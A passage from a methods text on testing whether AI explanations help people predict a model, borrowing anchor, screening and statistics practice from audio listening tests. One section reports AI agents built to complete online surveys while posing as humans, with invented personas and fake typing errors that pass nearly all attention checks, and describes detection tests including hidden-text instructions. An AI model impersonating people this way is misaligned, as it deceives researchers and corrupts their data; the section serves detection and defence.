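Suppose participants correctly predict 61% of a model's outputs with heatmaps and 60% without. The heatmaps may be uninformative, or the participants may have rushed, misunderstood the instructions, or faced questions that nobody could have answered. Before drawing a conclusion, the researchers should show that the test was sensitive enough to find a difference, as the ITU requires of listening tests.

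The most direct way to show that the procedure works is to give some participants an explanation that is certain to be informative. This requires a system whose rule the researchers know because they built it. For example, they could write a program that approves a loan whenever the applicant's debts are below 40% of income, and tell one group exactly that. The group should see the same screens and receive the same pay as everyone else. If its members predict 95% of the program's decisions, the procedure works, and the heatmaps are probably the reason for the 61%. If they predict only 62%, the researchers have learned nothing about heatmaps. Researchers can do something similar with a language model by training it to pursue an objective they chose.

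In Hase and Bansal's study, none of the five explanation methods significantly improved people's predictions on the film reviews. This could mean that the explanations were poor, or that people find it hard to predict a review classifier whatever they are told. A group given an explanation of known value would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The known rule used as a high anchor belongs to a different system from the model being studied, so the accuracy people reach with it is not a ceiling for that model. Running the explanation method on the built system as well lets researchers compare its results directly with those for the true rule. The rule should also be about as hard to apply as the real explanations, because success with a trivial rule shows only that participants were paying attention. A test that detects a gain of 35 points from the true rule could still miss a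 gain of 5 from a heatmap, so it is useful to include an anchor with an effect between those sizes.

### A ladder of known quality

Baer and colleagues built heatmap explanations at four known levels of quality. Each curve was a randomly wandering line of 200 points with one added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The line also had random bumps of similar size, so people could not easily pick out the added peak or valley without the heatmap. To make a heatmap less correct, the researchers slid the marked stretch sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the real feature. They kept the colours and smoothness the same. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one quality, first in 20 practice trials that revealed the AI's answer, then in 20 test trials that did not.

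| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy falls at every step. The drops between the 100% and 70% levels and between the 85% and 70% levels are statistically significant, so the test can distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones. It is unclear whether the first step, from 100% to 85%, affects accuracy. The estimated loss is 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

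When heatmap correctness fell from 70% to 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more in participants' accuracy. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70% correctness, below which extra errors no longer matter. A simpler explanation is that participants were already within five points of guessing at 70% correctness, so their accuracy could barely fall further. The two worst heatmaps may differ in ways that would show up in an easier task.

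Participants split into those who learned to predict the AI and those who did not, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, many participants scored either very well or close to chance, and relatively few scored near the average of 69%. In the groups with 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Worse heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI. Those who learned also seem to have done so early, since the average of the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial. The other groups' averages were never reliably above chance during practice.

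Two coders sorted the participants' descriptions of the AI's pattern and agreed on 173 of the 200 before discussing the rest. 37 participants named the peaks and valleys, 126 named something else, such as the trend of the curve, and 37 named nothing. Some participants, 23 in all, wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and not about the curve beneath it. They may not have understood what a heatmap is for.

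With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who named the right pattern also predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, only 8 of 17 did. Some of the other nine may have known the rule but had trouble applying it when the heatmap was slightly off. Baer and colleagues also point out that a brief mention of "peaks" was enough for an answer to be coded as correct, even if the person understood little else.

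Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI well. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that the worst heatmaps still informed more than a third of the people who saw them.

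This much control was possible because everything was artificial. There was no real AI, and the "model" followed a single rule without making mistakes. The heatmaps were wrong only in being shifted, whereas real methods can produce scattered marks or consistently favour the wrong features. Their correctness was also measured by overlap with a known region, while researchers compute faithfulness scores by deleting parts of an input, so a real method that scores 0.85 for faithfulness is not equivalent to the second rung of this ladder.

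The experiment would have been more informative with anchors at both ends. A group without heatmaps could have shown whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. A group that knew the rule would have shown how high accuracy can go, given that the random wandering sometimes hides the feature. It would also have shown whether the 28 people who scored below 80% with perfect heatmaps did not know the rule or were not trying.

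### When the reference is not the ideal

A codec is supposed to reproduce the original recording, so in a listening test the original is the right answer by definition. This isn't true when researchers use MUSHRA to test text-to-speech programs, which read sentences aloud. The usual reference is a recording of a person reading the same sentence, but a program may read it differently and just as well.

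In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) examined how the reference affects the grades. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 Hindi and Tamil listeners, who graded three text-to-speech systems. In the standard version of the test, listeners compared the samples with a labelled human recording, which was also hidden among the samples. In a second version, different listeners heard the human recording only as one of the unlabelled samples.

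| Average grade | Labelled reference | No labelled reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi: human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Hindi: best system | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| Tamil: human recording | 85.2 | 78.7 |
| Tamil: best system | 71.4 | 76.6 |

Without the label, the gap between human and machine shrank from 16.5 points to 7.6 in Hindi, and from 13.8 to 2.1 in Tamil. These smaller gaps are closer to the results of separate blind tests in which listeners compared the two directly. On a scale from −3 to +3, listeners put the best Hindi system only 0.10 below the human recording and the best Tamil system 0.24 above it. Varadhan and colleagues call the effect reference-matching bias, because listeners seem to grade how closely a voice matches the reference instead of how good it sounds. In Tamil, the label lowered the best system's grade and raised the human recording's by similar amounts. In Hindi, nearly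 all of the change was in the human recording's grade.

A human-written "ideal" explanation is likely to cause the same problem in a worse form. For the classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a person asked to write the ideal explanation for a photograph would probably mention the mane and hooves. Compared with this, a faithful explanation that points to the watermark looks like a mistake, while an unfaithful one that marks the horse looks excellent. The person has explained why the photograph shows a horse, not why the model classified it as one. The human voice in a speech test, by contrast, is at least a good example of what the programs are meant to produce.

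Researchers can still learn something from human-written explanations, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, if they treat them as one more condition. These explanations should not be labeled as the standard, and participants should use them to predict the model's outputs. If participants predict better with the machine's explanation than with the human's, the machine's explanation is better, even if the two have little in common. A human-written explanation can serve as a high anchor only if its author knows the model's actual rule.

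The low anchor can also fail. For Hindi, Varadhan and colleagues followed the standard and used a human recording with the high frequencies removed. Its average grade was 70.8, higher than that of any of the three systems. The filter had dulled the sound but kept the natural rhythm and intonation, which are difficult for text-to-speech systems to reproduce. For Tamil, the researchers instead degraded synthetic speech by flattening its pitch, slowing it down, mispronouncing some words and leaving out others. This anchor's average grade was 20.1.

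A low anchor must be poor in the quality the test measures. Some researchers have used explanations with grammatical errors as the inferior alternative, but these read badly and may still be just as informative as the corrected versions. For a test of understanding, the anchor should be well written but convey no information.

### When results depend on what else is in the test

Knowing which sounds are anchors can change the grades listeners give. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), two groups of eight students trained on the same sounds, but only one group learned which were the anchors. In the test, that group graded the same low-pass filters over 10 points lower when they stood out as anchors than when they appeared among other low-pass versions. The other group's grades were mostly consistent, in line with those of experienced listeners. The groups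 were small, but the result is one more reason not to tell participants that some of the explanations are placebos.

Grades also shift when nothing is labelled, because people tend to use the whole scale whatever they are rating. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this tendency in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. In an earlier test, listeners had rated samples from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems, from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources. No sample from the top 11 had received a 1 in the original test, but many did when listeners heard only those 11. One system lost 1.28 points with the same recordings because it was now the worst in the test.

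Some of that drop may be chance, since the researchers chose the top systems by their original scores, and a system that had been lucky the first time would tend to score lower the second time. Listeners also kept some sense of absolute quality and still gave more high ratings than low ones. But the pattern appeared in all four tests, and the largest drop in each was about one point. Cooper and Yamagishi mention the text-to-speech system Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed too much for a proper comparison, but improved competitors are one likely reason for the decline.

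Anchors reduce this bias but don't remove it. In an earlier MUSHRA experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi cite, grades changed with the mix of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same. Adding very good or very bad conditions also pushes the grades of the other conditions closer together. The original test found only two significant differences between pairs of the top 11 systems, while a test with just those 11 found 25.

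Ratings of explanations probably depend just as much on what else the raters see. Raters will probably score three machine-written explanations lower if they appear next to a polished human one, and higher if they appear next to an obvious placebo. An average of 3.8 out of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without a list of everything else the raters saw, and the results of two papers that report 3.8 and 4.2 may be consistent. The ITU's warning against using anchors to rescale grades between tests applies here too.

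Prediction accuracy is much better protected from the other items in a test, because a correct prediction stays correct whatever they are. But what participants remember can affect their predictions. Someone who has seen the true rule of the loan program will still know it when the next question comes with a heatmap. Someone who has read ten placebos may stop reading explanations and miss the real one. MUSHRA can show everything on one screen because listeners who have heard the original still hear the flaws in a codec. In a test of understanding, the high anchor needs its own group of participants, as in Baer and colleagues' design, or a separate built system whose rule doesn't help with the other questions. The placebo is usually best in a separate group as well.

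## Who should take part, and whose answers may be excluded?

In a listening test, the hidden reference and the anchors also help experimenters identify unreliable listeners. Someone who marks down an exact copy of the original, or gives top marks to a recording that has lost its treble, is probably guessing or not paying attention, and experimenters may discard that person's grades. Excluding participants who predict badly from a test of explanations is much riskier, because a participant's inability to use an explanation is evidence about that explanation.

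### Which listeners do audio engineers exclude?

Audio engineers can screen listeners before the test, after it, or both. For MUSHRA, the ITU recommends people with normal hearing and experience in critical listening. Experimenters check listeners' skill by having them grade some sounds more than once. Good listeners give the same sound similar grades each time and give different grades to sounds that differ.

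Post-screening uses the grades from the test itself. MUSHRA experimenters should exclude a listener who does either of these things:

- grades the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items
- grades the mid anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the items

In a test with 20 items, 15% is three, so four such grades are enough to exclude someone. But if more than a quarter of the listeners grade the mid anchor above 90 on an item, experimenters can't use that item to exclude anyone. The filter may have barely degraded that excerpt. A soft bass note, for example, has almost nothing above 7 kHz to remove.

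The flaws in a BS.1116 test are too small for fixed limits like these. Experimenters instead run a one-sided t-test on each listener's difference grades, to see whether their average is reliably below zero:

t = average difference grade / (standard deviation / √number of trials)

Suppose a listener's grades over 16 trials average −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then t = −0.4 / (0.8 / 4) = −2.0, which is beyond the usual limit of −1.75 for 16 trials, so the listener was probably hearing real flaws. If the average were −0.2, t would be −1.0, and the experimenters could reject all of that listener's data as guesswork. The ITU advises leaving easy items out of this calculation, because anyone can hear a large flaw, and a few easy items could make a poor listener look like an expert.

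ITU says that excluding listeners because their grades differ from the average is "never justifiable". It imagines a listener who identifies the codec on every trial but always gives it the lowest possible grade. Other listeners' grades may look much more sensible, but experimenters who start removing odd grades will soon be shaping the data to fit their expectations. If they distrust the results, they have to repeat the whole experiment with new listeners.

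Experimenters can check whether a listener identified the original sound because they know which one it is. They can't check a listener's grade for the codec in the same way, because the test is meant to find out what the right grade is. If they exclude listeners who disagree with the average, the remaining grades will appear to confirm it.

Even permitted exclusions can produce misleading results. If a codec has no audible flaws, every listener is guessing, and about one in 20 will pass the t-test by luck. If only their grades were kept, the codec would appear to have a flaw that nobody heard. Extra trials with known flaws guard against this.

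### How exclusions create false uplift

A BS.1116 test is meant to find out whether expert listeners can hear a codec's flaws, so researchers learn little about the codec from a listener who can't hear them. But a test of explanations is meant to find out whether people learn from them, so its results should include someone who reads an explanation carefully and learns nothing. More than half of the people who saw Baer and colleagues' perfectly correct heatmaps scored below 80%. A researcher who excluded those people would have concluded that such heatmaps work very well.

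Suppose 100 people predict a model's outputs without an explanation, and each scores 60%. Another 100 see an explanation that helps half of them, who score 80%, and confuses the other half, who score 40%. Their average is also 60%, so the uplift is zero. The researchers then exclude everyone in both groups who scored below 50%, assuming these people weren't trying. This removes nobody from the first group and 50 people from the second. The remaining 50 average 80%, so the explanation now appears to have an uplift of 20 points.

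Excluding participants who fail an attention check can have a similar effect, even if the explanation changes nobody's predictions. Suppose each group of 100 contains 20 strong participants who score 80%, 60 average ones who score 60%, and 20 weak ones who score 40%.

| Excluded from the explanation group | Excluded from the control group | Average with explanation | Average without | Apparent uplift |
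|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 20 weak | 20 weak | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 20 weak | Nobody | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| 20 weak | 20 strong | 65% | 55% | +10 |

The pattern in the last row could occur if long explanations exhaust the weak participants, while the shorter test without explanations bores the strong ones. Both groups lose 20 people, so a reader who sees only the exclusion rates would find nothing wrong. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that exclusions can bias a comparison even when failure rates are equal, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

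They also give a real example from an earlier survey experiment, in which Americans read an article about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. Nuclear weapons always had a 90% chance of success, while conventional weapons had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group. The original researchers dropped people who could not say afterwards how much more effective the nuclear weapons were, and found the most support for a nuclear strike in the 45% group. Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 people and kept everyone. This time, the 70% and 45% groups gave practically the same answers. Some of the people whom the original rule would have excluded had mistaken a moderate advantage for a large one, and that misreading was part of the article's effect.

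Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, examined 75 experimental papers from three leading political science journals. About a quarter dropped participants or split them into groups based on something the experiment itself could have affected. Doing this can bias the results in either direction and by any amount, so a researcher can't assume that exclusions merely remove noise.

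Explanation researchers often report too little for a reader to judge the risk. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, learned to predict an image classifier's outputs. In a task with two species of fox, 79 people passed all the screening, with 22, 31 and 26 in the groups for the three explanation methods. Chance could easily produce groups this uneven, but so could a method that made more people fail the screening. In a second task, with huskies and wolves, the paper gives a total of 84 people but groups of 32, 22 and 22, which add up to 76. Readers could resolve both questions if they knew how many people started and how many were excluded in each group.

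### Screening before assignment

The best remedy is to screen people before assigning them to groups. Nobody has seen an explanation at that stage, so explanations can't influence who fails. The screening task should also be separate from the main one. For example, researchers could tell everyone that a program approves loans when debts are below 40% of income, and ask what it would decide on five applications. A person who can't apply a rule they have just read either has trouble with the instructions or isn't trying. Such a person is the closest equivalent to a listener who misses a flaw that experts can hear.

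The task should be easy, because if only people who are good at logic puzzles can pass, the results will apply only to them. The ITU similarly warns that strict pre-screening of listeners makes a test more efficient but may limit the relevance of its results.

Some people will still drop out or ignore the questions later. Researchers should write one exclusion rule for all groups before they collect data, and report how many people it removed from each group. They should also report the uplift with and without the exclusions, starting with the result that includes everyone, because random assignment protects only that comparison.

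A person who quits may leave no answers to include. For such cases, Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate the limits within which the true effect must lie. In the last row of the table above, each group keeps 80 of its 100 people. Up to 20 of those 80 might have failed the check if they had been in the other group, and nobody knows which. The calculation therefore removes the 20 best scores from each group, and then the 20 worst instead:

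- average with the explanation: between 60% and 66.7%
- average without it: between 53.3% and 60%

For people who would have passed in either group, the uplift is therefore between 60 − 60 = 0 and 66.7 − 53.3 = 13.3 points. This range includes the true value, 0, whereas the simple comparison gave 10. If many people fail the check, the range may become too wide to be useful.

In a within-participants design, excluding a person removes them from every condition, so the conditions stay balanced. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people evaluated three alternative explanations of each of a model's verdicts on factual claims. Two extra items served as attention checks. Excluding anyone who failed them would have removed that person's answers for all three kinds of explanation. But exclusions no longer affect all conditions equally if the rule depends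 on how well people did with one particular explanation.

Single answers need a similar rule. In MUSHRA, experimenters look for grades far outside the middle half of the grades for the same sound. They may delete such a grade only if they find that an error caused it, such as faulty equipment, and they must give the reason in the test report. A researcher testing explanations could likewise delete an answer because the heatmap failed to load, but not because the answer was surprising.

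### Experts or crowd workers?

According to the ITU, the results of a listening test are in principle valid only for the group of listeners who took part. Audio engineers can accept this limit because if trained listeners in a quiet room hear no flaw, most people at home won't hear one either. But experts' success with AI explanations is weak evidence about everyone else, because experts may be able to understand a heatmap only with what they already know.

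In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared two levels of expertise. They gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was always correct and sometimes came with a mark on the relevant part of the image. The marks raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, and by 3.41% among radiologists, which was not significant. These results don't establish that marks help non-specialists more, because the gap between the two gains is smaller than the margin of error of either, and the researchers did not test it in their main statistical model. The physicians were diagnosing patients, so the results also don't show whether anyone understood the AI better.

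Most studies of explanations recruit non-experts, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), and many use crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Crowd workers often want to finish quickly and may spend less time with a system than its real users would. The survey recommends that researchers report what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, but few papers report all three.

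Suh and colleagues note that experts who aren't also working on the tool are hard to find, and collaborators make poor judges of their own work. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) used people with some knowledge of AI, most of whom probably knew little about explanation methods, out of concern that a wider pool would include people who didn't know what an AI task was. That choice is reasonable for explanations meant for developers, but it doesn't show whether a bank's customers would understand them.

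The choice of participants should depend on whom the explanation is claimed to inform. Crowd workers are a fair approximation of loan applicants, provided the task resembles reading a letter from a bank, but an explanation for radiologists can only be tested on radiologists.

### A crowdsourced MUSHRA test

Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) checked whether crowd workers can replace experts in audio listening tests. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, they ran the same test with expert listeners at the technology company Cisco and with crowd workers on the platforms MTurk and Prolific. The listeners graded four speech codecs, including one of Cisco's own, on 40 short recordings. Each recording received 4 to 6 grades from experts, about 15 from Prolific workers and about 25 from MTurk workers. The researchers repeated the online tests several months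 later.

In their adaptation of MUSHRA, the researchers used recordings that lasted 6.4 seconds on average, and they advise against showing crowd workers more than six versions of a recording at once. They used a heavily compressed recording as the anchor because listeners in a pilot had found it hard to compare a low-pass filter with the codecs. Before the test, participants had to recognise spoken digits in noise and complete a practice question, with feedback and up to three attempts.

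Listeners on both platforms ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts. Their grades had a correlation with the experts' of 0.95 on Prolific and about 0.9 on MTurk. The MTurk grades were further from the experts' than the Prolific grades were, and bunched towards the top of the scale. Yet the two MTurk runs had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so a repeatable result can still be inaccurate.

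The agreement was partly due to the screening. The researchers excluded listeners who, on more than 20% of the questions in a block, graded the anchor above the hidden reference or gave all the other sounds the same grade. This resembles the ITU's rule. But the researchers also removed outlying grades automatically, without checking each one for an error, which makes the remaining listeners look more consistent than they were. There were also few experts, and all of them worked for the company. Still, the study is good evidence that screened crowd workers can rank codecs. Predicting a model's outputs takes more reasoning than hearing a flaw, so researchers would need a similar comparison before assuming that crowd workers can stand in for experts at that task.

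### What the usual checks can catch

Online researchers use several quick checks, such as an attention check that tells participants to choose "strongly agree". A harder check, from *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, tells participants that a father failed to lift his son because "he was so weak" and asks which of the two was weak. The same review warns that strict checks can remove genuine participants, and that attention checks may make people think more carefully, which could change how they do on the task. All groups should therefore get the same checks at the same point.

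A comprehension check, which tests whether people understood the instructions, should separate questions about the task from questions about the explanation. Someone who doesn't know that they are supposed to predict the AI's answer, rather than the true one, is answering a different question from the one the test asks. If someone doesn't know what the red areas of a heatmap mean, however, that is a weakness of the heatmap, and nobody in the control group can fail that question. When people misunderstand the task, it is better to explain it again and let them retry, as Lechler and colleagues did with their practice question, than to exclude them.

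Tests of explanations that people listen to, such as those for sound classifiers, also need a headphone check, which uses sounds that are easy to compare over headphones but not over loudspeakers. To check equipment, Lechler and colleagues asked participants about their listening device and used the digit test. For heatmaps in red and blue, a short colour vision test would serve a similar purpose.

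### When an AI system answers the questions

All these checks assume that the participant is human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. It has an invented age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It usually declined to answer questions that are easy for a language model but hard for most people. It could also work out what a study was meant to show, so hiding the hypothesis from participants offers little protection against such an agent.

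Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an AI agent can complete a survey from a link much more easily than it can keep an account on a platform that monitors its members. They also distinguish such agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is useful because estimates of the problem vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of the submissions to one laboratory's studies. A later Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth.

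The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, which showed how often each test wrongly flags a human. Several tests were useless because many humans failed them. The researchers then used the five best tests on seven platforms.

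| Source | Responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate does not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. Some of the flagged responses may have come from humans who pasted in text, so the table doesn't give the exact share of AI agents. MTurk, which many explanation studies have used, did far worse than the rest. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

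The most effective test checked for signs of unusual typing, such as an unusually even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes a similar trap, in which invisible text told the reader to name hazelnut as their favourite ice cream. Response times are less reliable. Researchers who had treated unusual response times as a sign of bots later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that this evidence was insufficient.

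Zhang and colleagues' tests caught every agent that worked on its own, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. Falling prices could soon make such agents profitable, so researchers will have to keep changing their tests. The older checks are still worth using against careless or dishonest humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, in which some buyers speak little English.

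AI answers could distort a test of explanations in either direction. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but a fifth of the answers in both groups come from a language model that scores 90% with or without the explanation. The measured averages are then 66% and 72.4%, so the measured uplift is 6.4 points instead of 8. If the explanation instead raises the model's accuracy more than people's, the measured uplift will be too large. Some researchers deliberately use language models as participants, but they know which answers are the model's.

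Excluding AI-generated answers is justified in principle, since they don't show what a person learned. But excluding them can unbalance the groups, because people who get a long, difficult explanation may be more likely to use a chatbot. Researchers should therefore run the detection tests with the other screening, before assigning people to groups. Prediction tasks are often multiple choice and leave no typing to analyse, so everyone should write a few sentences during screening. A second written question at the end, the same for all groups, would show whether more people in one group started using a chatbot during the test.

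## How should the results be analysed, and how many people are needed?

After applying their exclusion rules, researchers need to check whether the remaining difference between conditions would appear again with other people and other items. An uplift of 8 points may come from the explanation, or from a few strong participants who were assigned by chance to the explanation group. The audio standards give detailed advice on this, but they cover the choice of listeners much more carefully than the choice of excerpts.

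### Plotting the scores

ITU tells MUSHRA experimenters to plot the raw data before doing anything else, because an average can hide two groups of people who responded quite differently. A histogram usually shows this. Experimenters can also calculate a bimodality coefficient:

b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here n is the number of scores and g is their skewness, or how lopsided they are. The excess kurtosis, k, is 0 for a bell curve and falls towards −2 as the scores split into two equal clusters. A value of b above 5/9, or about 0.56, suggests more than one cluster. For example, 50 scores with a skewness of 0.1 and an excess kurtosis of −1.5 give b = 1.01 / (−1.5 + 3.19) = 0.60. In a large sample, a bell curve gives 0.33 and evenly spread scores give 5/9.

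The coefficient can mislead, because a single lopsided cluster of scores can also produce a value above 5/9. This could happen in an easy test where most people score close to 100% and a few do badly. It is therefore best to use the coefficient together with the histogram.

If the results clearly form two clusters, ITU advises experimenters to analyse them separately. That is risky in a test of explanations, because the explanation may have determined who was in the upper cluster, and comparing only the high scorers would create the same false uplift as excluding the low ones. It is safer to report the share of each group that reached a fixed score. With fully correct heatmaps, for example, Baer and colleagues' participants tended to score either well or close to chance, so this share would describe them better than their average score of 69%.

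### Comparing several conditions

For MUSHRA grades, the ITU recommends a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each listener's grades with the same listener's other grades, so a listener who grades generously doesn't distort the result. The analysis also shows whether the gap between systems depends on the excerpt. A codec may sound as good as the original on a loud pop song, whose own distortion masks the codec's flaws, but clearly worse on a recording of a grand piano. An explanation method could also help on some kinds of input and not on others, which an overall average would hide.

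The analysis starts with one overall test of whether the systems differ at all. Testing every pair instead produces too many false positives. Five systems form ten pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.40

This formula assumes the tests are independent, but each system appears in four of the ten, so the true risk is somewhat lower, though still far above 5%.

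ITU suggests making only a few comparisons after the overall test and correcting them with Yosef Hochberg's method. The researcher sorts the p-values from largest to smallest and compares the largest with 0.05, the next with 0.05 / 2, the next with 0.05 / 3, and so on. Once one falls below its limit, that result and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons between their heatmap groups. They didn't correct for this, on the grounds that each comparison addressed a separate question. Applying Hochberg's method to their p-values gives:

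| Heatmap correctness | p-value | Limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 55% | 0.232 | 0.05 | No |
| 100% and 85% | 0.059 | 0.025 | No |
| 85% and 70% | 0.006 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 100% and 70% | 0.00012 | Not needed | Yes |
| 100% and 55% | 0.00002 | Not needed | Yes |

The same three comparisons are significant with or without the correction, so their conclusions don't depend on that choice.

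A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, especially in a large study. ITU therefore recommends also reporting effect sizes and plotting averages with 95% confidence intervals. This is simple for uplift because percentage points are easy to understand. A reader learns much more from "8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14" than from "p < 0.05".

### A permutation test

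Many statistical tests assume that the data roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if people form two clusters. A permutation test avoids the assumption by finding out what chance alone would do with the actual scores. ITU describes one for comparing two sets of grades, and it works equally well for two groups of participants:

1. Calculate the difference between the two groups' averages or medians.
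2. Put all the scores together and deal them at random into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the difference between the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 random differences.
5. Count how many are at least as large as the real one. If there are fewer than 500, the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

Suppose four people given an explanation score 70, 75, 80 and 85, and four people given none score 50, 55, 60 and 65. The averages differ by 20 points. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and only the actual division gives a difference that large in favour of the explanation, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014. If the researchers had not predicted the direction, they would also count the one division that gives 20 points the other way, and p would be about 0.029.

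The shuffle has to match the design. If each person answered 20 questions, the researcher should shuffle people rather than single answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If everyone worked both with and without the explanation, the researcher should randomly swap the two labels within each person, so that differences in ability still cancel out.

### Why items need sampling too

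Suppose 50 people predict a model's decisions on 20 loan applications, and the uplift is 8 points. The researchers want to conclude that the explanations inform people about the model, which decides on thousands of applications. But the explanations may happen to be unusually helpful on several of the 20 applications tested. Recruiting more people wouldn't reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how much the explanations help on the same 20 applications.

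The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973 that language researchers were making this mistake with words. They tested whether their results would hold for other people, but not whether they would hold for other words.

If p people each answer q items both with and without an explanation, the variance of the measured uplift has three parts:

variance = V(people) / p + V(items) / q + V(residual) / (p × q)

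V(people) is how much the uplift varies from person to person, and V(items) is how much it varies from item to item. V(residual) covers everything else, such as lucky guesses. The item term does not include p, the number of people, so adding people can't shrink it.

Suppose the standard deviations are 15 points for people, 20 for items and 60 for the residual. The variances are the squares of these, and the standard error is the square root of the total.

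| People | Items | People term | Item term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.5 | 20 | 3.6 | 5.3 points |
| 500 | 20 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.36 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 80 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20 each, all different | 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 points |

An uplift has to be about twice its standard error to be significant. An uplift of 8 points would not be significant with 20 items, even with 500 people, but 50 people would be enough with 80 items.

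The improvement in the last row takes the least extra effort. Each person still answers only 20 items, but everyone gets a different set, so the study covers 1,000 items. This is easy for researchers who test explanations, because they can run the model on as many inputs as they like. In a between-participants design, each set should go to one person in every group, so that all the conditions cover the same items. The analysis should then use a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between people and between items together.

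The audio standards give little help in judging whether results generalise beyond the material tested. A MUSHRA test may have as few as five excerpts, and experts choose them for difficulty rather than at random. ITU's analysis tests whether a completely different group of listeners would hear the same difference, but not whether it would appear with different excerpts. Random-effects models could test that, but ITU mentions them only for the case where two laboratories used different material, and says they are beyond the scope of its guidance. This may be acceptable for codecs, since a broadcaster mainly wants to know how a system performs on difficult material. It is harder to defend when the claim is that an explanation method informs people in general.

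Baer and colleagues' analysis has a similar gap because it compares participants' average scores, which accounts for differences between people but not between curves. The gap probably matters less in their study than it would with real data, because one program generated all the curves in the same way.

The same problem affects attempts to repeat a study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable items as well as new people, and often more items than the original. If a second team reuses the same 20 loan applications, any chance effects of choosing those applications will carry over into its results.

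### How many people?

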